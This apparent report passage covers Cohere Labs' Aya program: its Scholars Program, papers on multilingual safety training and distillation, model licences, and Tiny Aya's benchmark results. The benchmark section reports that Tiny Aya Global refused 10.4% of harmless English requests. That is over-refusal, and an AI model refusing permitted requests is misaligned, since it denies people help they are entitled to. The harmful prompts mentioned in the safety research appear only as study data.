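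The lab used ambassadors again for Aya Expanse, a later family of models covering 23 languages. On one slide, Cohere For AI says it invited 110 of them before the launch to help "shape how Aya worked for communities all over the world". On another, it describes their job as testing the model and raising awareness of it. Testers can have influence if the developers act on their reports, but neither slide gives an example of a resulting change.

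## Mentoring, paid research places and open releases

Aya's volunteers were unpaid, but Cohere Labs also pays some newcomers a salary to do research. Its other main way of widening access to AI is to release models and data to people who will probably never work for the company.

### The Scholars Program

Scholars work full-time and remotely with the lab's researchers for eight months, for an "industry competitive salary" according to Cohere Labs' *Charting new paths into ML research*. They do not have to propose a project, because the lab matches them with one. They need no publications, but they do need strong engineering skills. In *Research Scholar*, its advertisement for the cohort running from 12 January to 29 August 2026, Cohere asked applicants to show these skills through open-source work, earlier jobs or a portfolio. It did not sponsor visas, though this matters less for a remote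 job.

Cohere Labs counts three cohorts since 2023, with scholars from 18 countries, 14 published papers and more than 25 mentors. These figures probably exclude the 2026 cohort, since the program starts once a year and the 2023, 2024 and 2025 cohorts account for all three.

It is unclear whether the program is still running. Cohere's website menu linked to it in a copy of Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* from 10 November 2026, but not on a blog post that Cohere dated 4 December. The missing link doesn't show that the program has ended, since companies rearrange their menus for many reasons. Better evidence would be whether applications opened in August 2026 for a cohort starting in January 2027, as they would on the usual schedule.

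### What scholars have worked on

Fadaee co-authored at least three of the papers that the lab lists as scholars' work. One is *To Code, or Not To Code?*, on training models with computer code. On the other two, *LLM See, LLM Do* and *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Fadaee is the second-to-last author and Hooker the last. Fadaee and Hooker were also corresponding authors, along with each paper's first author, which suggests that the two of them supervised the work.

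Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, tried to make one model safer in several languages at once. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 in each language and 7,419 in total. The writers marked each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local one, which only people who know the culture would recognise. About a third were local. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the Philippine school system has left out, should not be educated.

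This was too little data for training, so the researchers used Cohere's Command R+ model to write variations on 100 prompts per language. Two models answered each new prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the better answer. The researchers then trained an early version of Aya 23, a later Aya model, to favour the answers GPT-4 had picked. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data. Across six languages, the share of harmful answers fell by 54.7% relative to the original model, and the new model's answers to ordinary requests won 71% of comparisons with the original's.

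Training only on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. This is a good reason to ask speakers about their own cultures, even if the aim is a model that is safe everywhere. GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so its preferences may have biased the findings, but Aakanksha and colleagues also checked its judgments against human ones.

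Luísa Shimabucoro, a scholar in 2024, was the first author of the other paper. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a "student" model learns from answers written by a "teacher" model. The researchers used the Alpaca prompts, which are mostly harmless, with six student-teacher pairs. Some students' answers more than doubled in length. Toxicity scores rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairs, and by up to 40%. Students did not always become more like their teachers, so developers cannot predict the side effects just by examining the teacher.

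The researchers also found a way to use this sensitivity. They collected several answers to each prompt x and trained the student only on the answer y with the best score on some measure f:

chosen answer = the y that maximises f(x, y)

For toxicity, they chose the lowest score instead. The method raised the variety of words in answers by up to 43% and cut toxicity by up to 40%. It works with any property a program can score, including those that ordinary training cannot optimise directly.

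### Ergün and the problem with success stories

Most newcomers enter through the unpaid open science community. Members can publish under the affiliation "Cohere Labs Community", which is useful to people without a university or employer. In the Cohere Labs post *From Showing Up to Leading*, Ahmad Anis describes joining after seeing a post by Hooker, becoming a community lead for Asia and later publishing a first-author workshop paper. Anis also helped run a free summer school in July 2025, which had over 2,000 registrations and more than 1,300 participants in live sessions. Fadaee is among those thanked in the Cohere Labs post for building and supporting the community.

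Irem Ergün, the community member who later joined Cohere's staff, now works on reinforcement learning there. Her professional profile on The Org, *Irem Ergun*, dates her job as a machine learning engineer at Cohere from January 2023. The lab opened in June 2022, so she was an outside member for seven months at most. The community may well have led her to the job, but by then she already had a master's degree in computer science, several years of research in cryptography and privacy-preserving machine learning, and some experience of teaching the subject.

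Stories like hers cannot measure access because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. Cohere Labs does not publish the number of scholars or applicants on its program page. Fourteen papers would mean something different if 100 people had applied than if 10,000 had. The number of countries doesn't show whether scholars came from poor families or top universities. A proper test would need data on applicants' countries and previous experience, and would compare scholars' careers with those of people who narrowly missed a place.

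*Cohere Labs Scholars Program 2026* (Stöffelbauer, 2025) is a rare account by a rejected applicant. The application consisted of a personal statement of under 500 words and a five-minute video on how to extend one of Cohere's recent papers. Stöffelbauer, who had worked as a data scientist at Microsoft and Skyscanner, was rejected in the first round. One case is weak evidence of how selective the program is. But the video task surely favours people who already know how to read a research paper critically, even though the lab does not require research experience.

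### The case for open releases

Few communities that speak a neglected language could afford to train a model from scratch. Cohere pretrained Tiny Aya on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, using six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Once a company has released a model's weights, speakers can study the model's mistakes, adapt it with their own examples and check the developer's claims about their language.

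Fadaee and Hooker both co-authored two papers that make this argument. In the conclusion of *Aya Model*, on which Hooker is last author, the team said it released its resources under "fully permissive, open-source compliant licenses" to support a multilingual world. In *Tiny Aya* (2026), on which Fadaee is last author, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues call for "systems that enable meaningful participation in their development and evolution". These are joint statements, so they don't show whether Fadaee and Hooker would put the case differently. Madeline Smith, the lab's community lead, made the argument in her own name in December 2026, when she told Cohere that open models allow independent scrutiny and "give the research community a more active role in shaping the field".

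The licences have become less permissive since the first release. Aya 101 came out under Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2024, *Aya*), and so did the volunteers' data. The lab released the later models under CC BY-NC, a non-commercial licence.

| Model | Release | Languages | Licence | May a local business sell a product built on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | February 2024 | 101 | Apache 2.0 | Yes, if it includes the licence and keeps the notices |
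| Aya 23 | May 2024 | 23 | CC BY-NC | Only with Cohere's permission |
| Aya Expanse | October 2024 | 23 | CC BY-NC | Only with Cohere's permission |
| Aya Vision (text and images) | March 2025 | 23 | CC BY-NC | Only with Cohere's permission |
| Tiny Aya | February 2026 | 70 | CC BY-NC | Only with Cohere's permission |

Suppose a company in Lagos wants to sell a homework helper in Yoruba. Aya 23, Aya Expanse and Aya Vision do not cover the language. The company could build on Aya 101 without asking permission, but that model is almost three years old. To use Tiny Aya, it would have to contact Cohere's sales team, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base*. A teacher could use Tiny Aya in class for free after entering a name, affiliation and country and ticking a box to agree to non-commercial use.

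### Tiny Aya's languages and results

In early 2024, Aya 101 outperformed two earlier multilingual models, mT0 and BLOOMZ, on most tasks and covered twice as many languages. Newer models have long since overtaken it.

Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and covers 70 languages, including ten from Africa but no indigenous languages of the Americas. It comes as a base model, a general chat model called Tiny Aya Global and three regional versions. Salamanca and colleagues filled gaps in the fine-tuning data with machine translation and answers from larger models, which is cheaper than asking speakers to write, as Aya originally did.

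They compared Tiny Aya Global with models of similar size, including Google's Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Harder requests, many on code and mathematics, 66 languages | 67.4 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| Mathematics problems, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
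| The same problems, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Translation, 55 languages | 46.0 | 41.9 | 40.1 |
| General knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |

Tiny Aya is a good choice for translation, everyday writing and African languages, but a poor one for general knowledge or for mathematics in well-resourced languages. It also gave safe answers to 91.1% of harmful prompts across ten languages, the highest rate in the comparison. However, Cohere's model Command A judged these answers and had also helped write the training data, so an outside judge might rate them lower. The drawback of this caution is that Tiny Aya Global refused 10.4% of harmless English requests in another test, compared with 3.6% for Gemma.

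Later research complicates the claim that Tiny Aya performs evenly across languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with models of up to 9 billion parameters and found a strong skew towards the best-resourced languages, with weak results in low- and mid-resource ones. Some of the other models were more than twice its size, and the test included languages that Tiny Aya does not claim to support, such as Abkhaz. A model can also score well on open-ended answers and still have gaps in more specific linguistic knowledge. Even so, the results are a good reason to test Tiny Aya in a small language before using it there.

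*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Fadaee co-authored, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The paper found that the site showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open models and removed fewer of the closed ones. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the resulting data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

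### Who can use the models, and for what

The non-commercial licence seriously limits the lab's aim of widening access. Local businesses are among the most likely to turn a model into something people use every day, and a three-person start-up will find it harder than a bank to negotiate with a foreign company's sales team. Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time* describes Aya's models as "openly licensed", which overstates the openness of four of the five in the table. The lab's answer to the access problem is mainly about users other than businesses. According to BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*, Cohere said at the launch that Tiny Aya was for local devices, classrooms and community labs.

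The model card gives no reason for the restriction. A likely one is that Cohere pretrained Tiny Aya itself and also sells language models, whereas Aya 101 was built on mT5, which Google had already released openly. Commercial terms can also hinder research. Cohere's terms forbade using its models' output to train other models, so Aakanksha and colleagues needed a special exception to train on answers from Command R+. Outsiders repeating the experiment would need the same exception.

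A free model is useless to people who cannot run it, so Salamanca and colleagues at the lab compressed Tiny Aya to 2.14 gigabytes by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantization. The compressed model produced about 32 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and about 10 on an iPhone 13, which is four years older. Compression lowered the average score on the test of open-ended requests by 1.4 points, and scores tended to fall more in languages with little text on the web.

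Adapting the model takes more computing power than a phone has. Salamanca and colleagues fine-tuned their regional versions on 16 H100 chips in less than a day, or at most 384 chip-hours per run. At a guessed price of three US dollars per chip-hour, a run would cost at most about 1,150 dollars. A university could pay this, but it would also need suitable data and someone who knows how to do the training. Community members sometimes find sponsors. Cohere Labs reports that Ram Kadiyala is helping to start a language model project for South Asian languages with computing power from the company Anyscale.

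Cohere Labs' *Build real-world impact with AI* describes the lab's Catalyst Grants, which help people who lack their own computers. The grants give academics and public-interest groups free credits for Cohere's models, which run on the company's servers. Researchers at the University of Turku in Finland have used a grant to study AI tools for teachers, and Cohere recently funded Lemy, a Toronto non-profit tool that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services. But credits run out, and grantees have less independence than people with a downloaded model. Those who work on safety must report any vulnerabilities to Cohere immediately and share their papers at least four weeks before publication. Advance notice is reasonable for security flaws but awkward for research that criticises the company.

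Openness also carries a risk that no licence can remove, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. The lab relies on safety training and an acceptable-use policy, but someone with a copy can ignore the policy and retrain the model. Retraining can also cause harm unintentionally. In a study by Shimabucoro and colleagues, student models became more toxic after training on ordinary prompts, perhaps because they forgot some of their earlier safety training. For a model as small as Tiny Aya, the added danger is probably modest, since people who want to misuse a model can already get stronger open-weight ones. This argument would be much weaker for a frontier model.

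Researchers use the models. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) describes fine-tuning Tiny Aya Global for 36 European languages. In Scottish Gaelic, which is not on the model's official language list, a score for how closely its answers matched reference answers rose from 0.791 to 0.835. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) used a compressed Aya 23 to study how a model handles English and Hindi internally, which requires access to the weights. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) compared Aya 101 with other models for translating emergency information. A member of the lab's community noticed in April 2024 that Aya could not process images and proposed Maya, an open-source model that handles images and text in eight languages.

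These examples show that open releases help researchers who want to inspect or adapt a model. But they are all research projects, so they provide little evidence of whether speakers of neglected languages use Aya in schools, clinics or businesses. Download counts would not settle that either, since one person can download a model many times and never use it.
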